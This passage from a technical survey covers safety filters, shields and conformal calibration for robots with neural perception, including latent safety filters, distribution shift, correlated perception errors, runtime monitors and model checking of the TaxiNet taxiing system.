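where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Control theorists call W a control Lyapunov function. Three components then work in sequence:

1. A simple controller proposes an action that moves the average particle towards the goal.
2. The information-gathering controller finds the closest action that also reduces W fast enough.
3. The safety filter corrects the result where necessary.

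The tests included two simulated tasks in which the robot had to move away from its goal to find out where it was. In Lightdark, the robot moves along a line and gets its best measurements at the edge of the unsafe area. In Antenna, it moves in a plane and measures its distance to an antenna. Each cell gives the share of 100 runs that reached the goal, the share that stayed safe, and the share that did both.

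| Controller | Lightdark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Goal controller alone | 51%, 100%, 51% | 53%, 37%, 33% |
| With safety filter | 51%, 100%, 51% | 5%, 98%, 5% |
| With information gathering | 100%, 3%, 3% | 97%, 41%, 40% |
| With both | 99%, 100%, 99% | 95%, 98%, 95% |
| Best tree-search planner | 66%, 79%, 56% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

In Antenna, the safety filter kept the robot safe, but it could not reach its goal. Information gathering without the filter led the robot into danger, especially in Lightdark, where the best place to take measurements borders the unsafe area. The comparison put the tree-search planners, which solve constrained POMDPs, at a disadvantage because they limit an expected cost and had to use distances as proxies for reaching the goal and avoiding danger.

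In a third task, a robot finds its position by bumping into walls, which are not part of the unsafe area. The filter had to use α = 0.1 because a stricter setting would have kept the robot from moving. For runs of 50 measurements, this guarantees only that the chance of staying safe is at least 0.5%. In practice, 97% of runs stayed safe at the settings that required fast information gathering. Setting c to allow slower information gathering shortened the average path from about 7.4 m to 3.7 m, but reduced the share of safe runs to 91%.

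The hardware was a platform floating on air bearings, which resembled a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. It detected bumps with a motion sensor and tracked 8,000 particles, and the safety filter ran 50 times a second. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall to find its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped again before reaching its goal. These example runs show that the method is fast enough for a real machine, but they don't measure its failure rate. The platform also relied on an external motion-capture system for its speed measurements, with noise added on purpose.

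The information-gathering controller and the safety filter can also work against each other and trap the robot. In one simulation where this happened, the robot escaped when a rule switched it to the most informative direction after one second without new information. This rule is not guaranteed to work every time.

### Filters that learn from images

Each of these barrier functions needs a formula in terms of measurable quantities. Nobody can easily write one for "the tower of blocks is about to fall". Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built for such cases. Like the image-based agents trained under a cost budget, it compresses camera images into a latent state z and learns to predict the next one. The designer builds the filter in three steps:

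1. Record runs of the robot and label each moment as a visible failure or not. Train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
2. Within the learned model, compute a value V by

 V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min( ℓ(z), maximum over a of V(z′) )

 where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a.
3. Train a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest V(z′).

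With γ close to 1, V is roughly the lowest value that ℓ will reach if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. A tower that is still standing but certain to fall already has a negative V. When a controller or a person proposes an action, the filter predicts z′ and lets the action through if V(z′) is above a small threshold; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

### What happens on unfamiliar images

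The filter relies on the model's predictions of the future, which can be wrong. Seo and colleagues trained a model on data from a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. The model then predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place outside it. A filter built on this model would let the car drive in.

UNISafe addresses this problem by training several networks to predict the next latent state and measuring how much they disagree. The networks disagree where they have had too little training data. Randomness alone does not make them disagree, because they all learn the same broad range of outcomes. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right, so V also falls in situations where the robot cannot avoid reaching unfamiliar states.

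Conformal prediction sets the threshold for "strong", using recorded runs that the networks did not train on. Since nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, the calibration covers only familiar ones. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table covers 1,000 random starting positions. "Unfinished" means the robot ran out of time.

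| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure labels only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance in place of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the robot still failed in one in five runs. The variant based on total variance failed slightly less often, mainly because it also intervened when the outcome was merely random and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. A filter trained without any examples of failure performed about as well as the one trained on failure labels alone.

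Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter without a measure of unfamiliarity. They do not claim a guarantee for the whole filter. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe situation and that nothing distracting appears in the images, and note that the model's predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

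*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter while the robot is running. After each step, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the new image. It uses the size of recent mismatches to set a range of plausible latent states, then judges safety by the lowest safety value among them. The filter therefore becomes more conservative only after prediction errors appear.

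### Hazards missing from the latent state

Comparing two latent states cannot reveal information that both omit. The cooking robot's latent states omit temperature because its images don't show it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a model can also discard a hazard that is plainly visible in its images.

They simulated a ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The filter received two camera images along with the ball's position and speed, so it could learn about the block only from the images. If it refused an action, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

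- The planner's own latent state, from a model trained without safety labels.
- A latent state from the same kind of model, trained to predict the safety labels as well.
- A separate, much smaller safety encoder trained only on safety labels.

For each design, they trained a classifier to score actions and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should let through at most 2% of hazardous actions. The last two columns come from 150 further runs with a planner, 109 of which had a reachable goal.

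| Input to the filter | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Latent state trained with labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

All three filters missed close to 2% of hazards, the rate they were calibrated for, as the theory predicts. But that figure averages over all hazards, and the filter on the planner's latent state missed 15% of those caused by the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. This filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It compensated by refusing many safe actions, so the ball often never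 reached its goal.

Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by sorting similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains ten safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid the hazard only by refusing all eleven. On the planner's latent state, about 96% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 45% for the safety encoder. The percentages depend on cell size, but the safety encoder also had the lowest percentage with larger and smaller cells.

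The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it received the exact state, including the block's position. Missing information therefore doesn't explain all the unnecessary refusals, and the safety encoder also seems to put the information in a form that is easier to use.

The separate encoder mainly helps the ball reach goals. Its filter had the most collisions of the three, nearly all with walls, though the other two filters stopped the ball before it reached a goal or hit anything in 61% and 68% of the runs with a reachable goal. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% limit does not formally cover the actions a planner proposes. The results also come from one simulated maze and one world model.

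## When do measured perception error rates stop holding?

The shields, planners and filters described so far rely on error measurements made beforehand, expressed as a table of error rates, a conformal threshold or a maximum error ε. A new policy can take the agent to states that differ from those in the measurements. A change in light, weather or hardware can make the network misread the same states more often. Errors can also repeat from one image to the next, although most of the calculations treat them as independent.

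### A new policy visits different states

A new policy can substantially lower conformal coverage even when the error rates for each state stay valid. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) simulated a robot navigating with a perception system whose calibration gave coverage only on average. Changing one weight in the planner's cost function raised the misdetection rate from 54% to 64%. With a calibration method designed to withstand such changes, the rates were 0% before the change and 2% after. Under the ordinary calibration, the same change cut collisions from 14% to 2%, so the misdetection rate alone is a poor measure of how safe a planner is.

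Error rates for each state can also change with the policy if the states are coarse. Suppose the ledge camera misses 10% of ledges from close up and 50% from further away, and three-quarters of the test images show ledges from close up. The measured miss rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a new policy makes the robot judge half of all ledges from further away, the miss rate rises to 0.3 with the same camera, and the chance of a ledge after a "clear" report rises from 5% to 7.3%. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same problem for predictions of how other agents will move. Its method divides the states into regions and adds a margin for changes within each region, which requires an assumption about how quickly the errors vary.

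### Recalibrating for the new policy

Recalibrating with data from the current policy changes that policy again, as with the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a robot that keeps a set distance from a pedestrian, who reacts to how it drives. The reaction changes the distance the robot needs to keep, which in turn changes its policy.

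*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with this by updating the policy in rounds and adding an offset to each calibrated threshold to cover the next policy. Suppose the wall robot's calibrated error bound is 0.30 m, and the next policy can change the largest error in any run by at most 0.05 m. The robot then uses 0.35 m for the next round, collects new data and recalibrates. Someone has to supply the 0.05 m bound, though, and it could be wrong if a slightly different path takes the robot past a window with strong glare.

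Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old images instead. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) credits the method to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019). It weights each calibration image by its state's frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one. If the share of ledges rises from 20% to 50% of steps, each ledge image counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each clear image 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. Missed ledges then make up 10% of the weighted sample, more than the 5% that 95% coverage allows the sets to leave out. The procedure therefore puts both states in every set, which restores the coverage but makes the robot drive slowly everywhere, with no benefit from its camera.

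The weights have to be right. An engineer who estimated the new share of ledges at 24% would leave out the missed ledges, and the actual coverage would be 90%. Two states require estimating only one number, but for images or whole trajectories the engineer has to estimate a ratio of two probability densities in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls that task ill-posed and notes that estimation errors void the guarantee.

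### Light, weather and hardware

These corrections for a new policy don't help if the network starts to misclassify the same states more often. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 621 of the dark images as centred and angled left, and 499 correctly.

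The paper then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming a probability of at least 0.9 that it starts centred and straight.

| Lighting | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| 20 bright steps, then 20 dark | 32.3% |
| 20 dark steps, then 20 bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table of rates from all images | 30.7% |

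If an engineer doesn't sort the images by condition, the resulting single table puts the risk ten times too high for a bright day and at little more than half its true value for a dark one. Separate tables fix this, but only for the conditions someone listed. They require labelled images for every state in every condition, and an agent that uses them while it runs must also know which condition it is in.

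Scarbro and Mangal call a change in the rates themselves deployment shift and use their intervals to absorb some of it. But the intervals account only for the uncertainty from estimating the rates on a limited number of images. If a scratched lens raises the ledge camera's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.5, the shielded robot's harm rises from 0.004 to 0.010 per step. An interval from 1,000 ledge images ends at 0.226 and one from 50 images ends at 0.337, so neither contains the new rate. The larger sample also leaves less room for change. A support-based shield is unaffected because it uses only the list of possible errors, which already included a missed ledge. A safety filter with a fixed error bound also remains valid as long as no error exceeds ε.

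Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited change in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses it for planning among other road users, whose behaviour may differ from the training data because of traffic density or road visibility. In the simplest form of the method, the designer assumes that the probability of any event differs by at most x between calibration and use, and requests x more coverage. If the ledge camera's miss rate might rise from 0.2 to 0.3, x is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points, so the designer requests 97% to be sure of 95%. At 97% the sets have to cover missed ledges, and the robot again drives slowly everywhere. If the miss rate might rise to 0.5, x is 6 points and the designer would have to request 101%, which is impossible.

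Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the kind of change. After each step it updates the permitted miscoverage αₜ by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η (α − errₜ)

where η is a step size and errₜ is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance at one miss in twenty. The guarantee holds on average over time. In 1,000 steps the sets may miss the truth 50 times, and all 50 misses may fall within one patch of fog. The robot also still needs a second sensor to tell it when a set was wrong.

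### Errors that repeat

With independent errors, a second "clear" report about the same place lowered the chance of a ledge from 5% to 1.1%, so the belief shield allowed fast driving at β = 0.98. But a shadow that hides the ledge in the first picture probably hides it in the second too. Suppose a share r of second readings repeat the first, and the rest are independent. The table shows the true chance of a ledge after two "clear" reports, and the harm if the shield still computes 1.1% and lets the robot drive fast.

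| Share of second readings that repeat the first | Chance of a ledge after two "clear" reports | Harm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 0.0008 |
| 20% | 1.9% | 0.0014 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.0024 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.0040 |

If the second reading always repeats the first, it adds no information and the harm is five times what the engineer expects. More pictures make the mistake worse. After ten "clear" reports about the same place, Bayes' rule, assuming independent errors, puts the chance of a ledge at about one in 23 million, while the true chance is still one in twenty.

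Methods that combine reports over time are therefore the most exposed. The envelope shield of Scarbro and Mangal is partly protected because it allows the error rates to take any value within their intervals at each step. If one miss makes the next more likely, the effect is a higher miss rate at the next step. With the interval from 50 images, which ends at 0.337, the shield covers repeats of up to about 17%. A memoryless shield is unaffected at any single decision. Conformal calibration on whole runs also remains valid, because each run counts as one data point however its errors cluster.

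Repeated errors matter for driving, too. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its perception system sometimes failed to detect. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position in several consecutive frames, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. The paper therefore requires a formula that links error rates for single frames to the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ between conditions, since rain or snow may cause errors in many frames at once.

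An engineer who knows the common cause can add it to the hidden state. Take the robot whose lens is dirty in one run out of five, so that the camera misses every ledge in those runs and none in the others, and add the usual 5% of false alarms. A clean lens then produces "clear" on 76% of steps and a dirty one on 96%. After 20 "clear" reports in a row,

Pr(dirty) = (0.2 × 0.96²⁰) / (0.2 × 0.96²⁰ + 0.8 × 0.76²⁰) ≈ 0.96

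so a robot that tracks the state of its lens would slow down. It would also slow down, wrongly, on a long stretch of ground that has no ledges.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

The robot in that example detects a fault without learning where the ledges were. Perception monitors generally have to work this way because they cannot compare readings with the true state at run time, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out. Instead, they look for signs that a reading is unreliable, such as the disagreement between networks that Seo and colleagues use.

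Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that link certain patterns of neuron activity to large errors, and rejected any image that matched one. Of the 11,108 test images, 82% passed. Accuracy on the images that passed was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% on the full set. By their counts, the network had misread the heading in 58% of the rejected images, so the monitor picked out unreliable images fairly well. But about two-thirds of all heading errors were in images that passed.

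When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. In the model of this system, each new image is rejected with probability 0.179, whether or not the previous one was rejected, so the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.006. If low sun caused the first rejection, the next two images will probably be rejected too, and the aircraft will abort far more often than the model predicts.

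### Model-checking the closed loop

Error rates alone do not show how often the aircraft will leave the taxiway, since some errors matter more than others and the effects add up over many steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the risk for the whole system in four steps:

1. Take the network's error rates from its confusion matrix, the table of report counts for each true state.
2. Write down which action the controller takes for each report, and how each action changes the aircraft's true position and heading.
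3. Combine the two into a Markov chain, in which every true state leads to each possible next state with a known probability.
4. Let a model checker compute the probability of reaching an error state within N steps.

Suppose the aircraft is at the left edge of the taxiway and pointing left, so it must turn right at once. The controller turns it right unless the network classifies its position as the centre (probability 0.382) and its heading as straight ahead (probability 0.043). If both errors occur, the aircraft continues straight and leaves the taxiway. The probability of this is 0.382 × 0.043 = 0.016. In another 36% of images, the network mistakes the left edge for the position next to it, which is harmless because the controller responds to both positions in the same way.

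The multiplication is valid only if errors in position and heading are independent. If the same poor images caused both, the chance could be as high as 0.043. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table for position and heading would be more precise. They also assume that the test images are independent samples and that the mix of images for each state never changes, and leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

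The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. Another program, which accounts for the limited number of images by computing confidence intervals, could not get beyond four steps in two hours. It also treated any error absent from the data as impossible.

A model checker can also analyze a system without assuming a particular policy for the agent. Scarbro and colleagues used one to find the highest probability of failure over all the actions that their conformal shield allows. The result therefore covers an agent that is still learning, whose policy is not yet known.

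### Counting failures in trials

The alternative is to run the complete system many times and count the failures. This method needs no table of error rates, and it works even if errors repeat within a run, as long as the runs are independent. If k of N runs fail, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With no failures in 200 runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

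Two-sided intervals, computed by the Clopper–Pearson method, are somewhat wider:

| Failures in 200 runs | Observed failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 51 | 25.5% | 19.6% to 32.1% |

The last row is the envelope shield's result on TaxiNet. Two hundred runs are enough to tell a poor shield from a good one, but far too few to certify that a system fails at most once in 10,000 runs. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

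The result also applies only to the policy and conditions tested. If an engineer carries out all 200 runs on one sunny afternoon, the runs sample the weather only once.

### Testing an old model in a new place

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine model checking with a test of whether the model still applies in a new environment. They build a model with an interval for each error rate and compute the lowest probability of success within those intervals. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within these intervals.

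For the ledge camera, the miss-rate interval from 1,000 images is 0.176 to 0.226. Suppose the engineer takes 100 ledge images at a new site and treats all miss rates as equally likely beforehand. If the camera misses the ledge in 30 of them, the probability that the new rate lies in the interval is about 4%. If it misses 20, the same share as before, the probability is only 47%, because 100 images are too few to estimate the rate that precisely. With 200 misses in 1,000 new images, the probability reaches 95%. Wider intervals would be easier to confirm but give a weaker safety result, and Peper and colleagues find the same trade-off in their experiments.

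They compared predicted and observed success for a simulated agent that moves to a target whose position it estimates with random errors. The model predicted success in at least 58% of runs. In four tests with the original errors, the agent succeeded in every run, and the calculated confidence that the model applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten further tests, a constant bias of 2.45 to 3 units in the estimates cut the success rate to between 51% and 2.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

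These cases were easy because the agent had to get within 2 units of the target, and every bias in the test was larger than that. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether the model still applied to them, but small changes are the ones an engineer is most likely to overlook. They also used the median confidence over all states, which barely changes if the error rates change in only a few dangerous states. Their theorem covers a stricter version that uses the lowest confidence of any state, but that figure is too low to be useful when some states have few images. They plan to apply the method to racing drones and to aircraft that use cameras to land.
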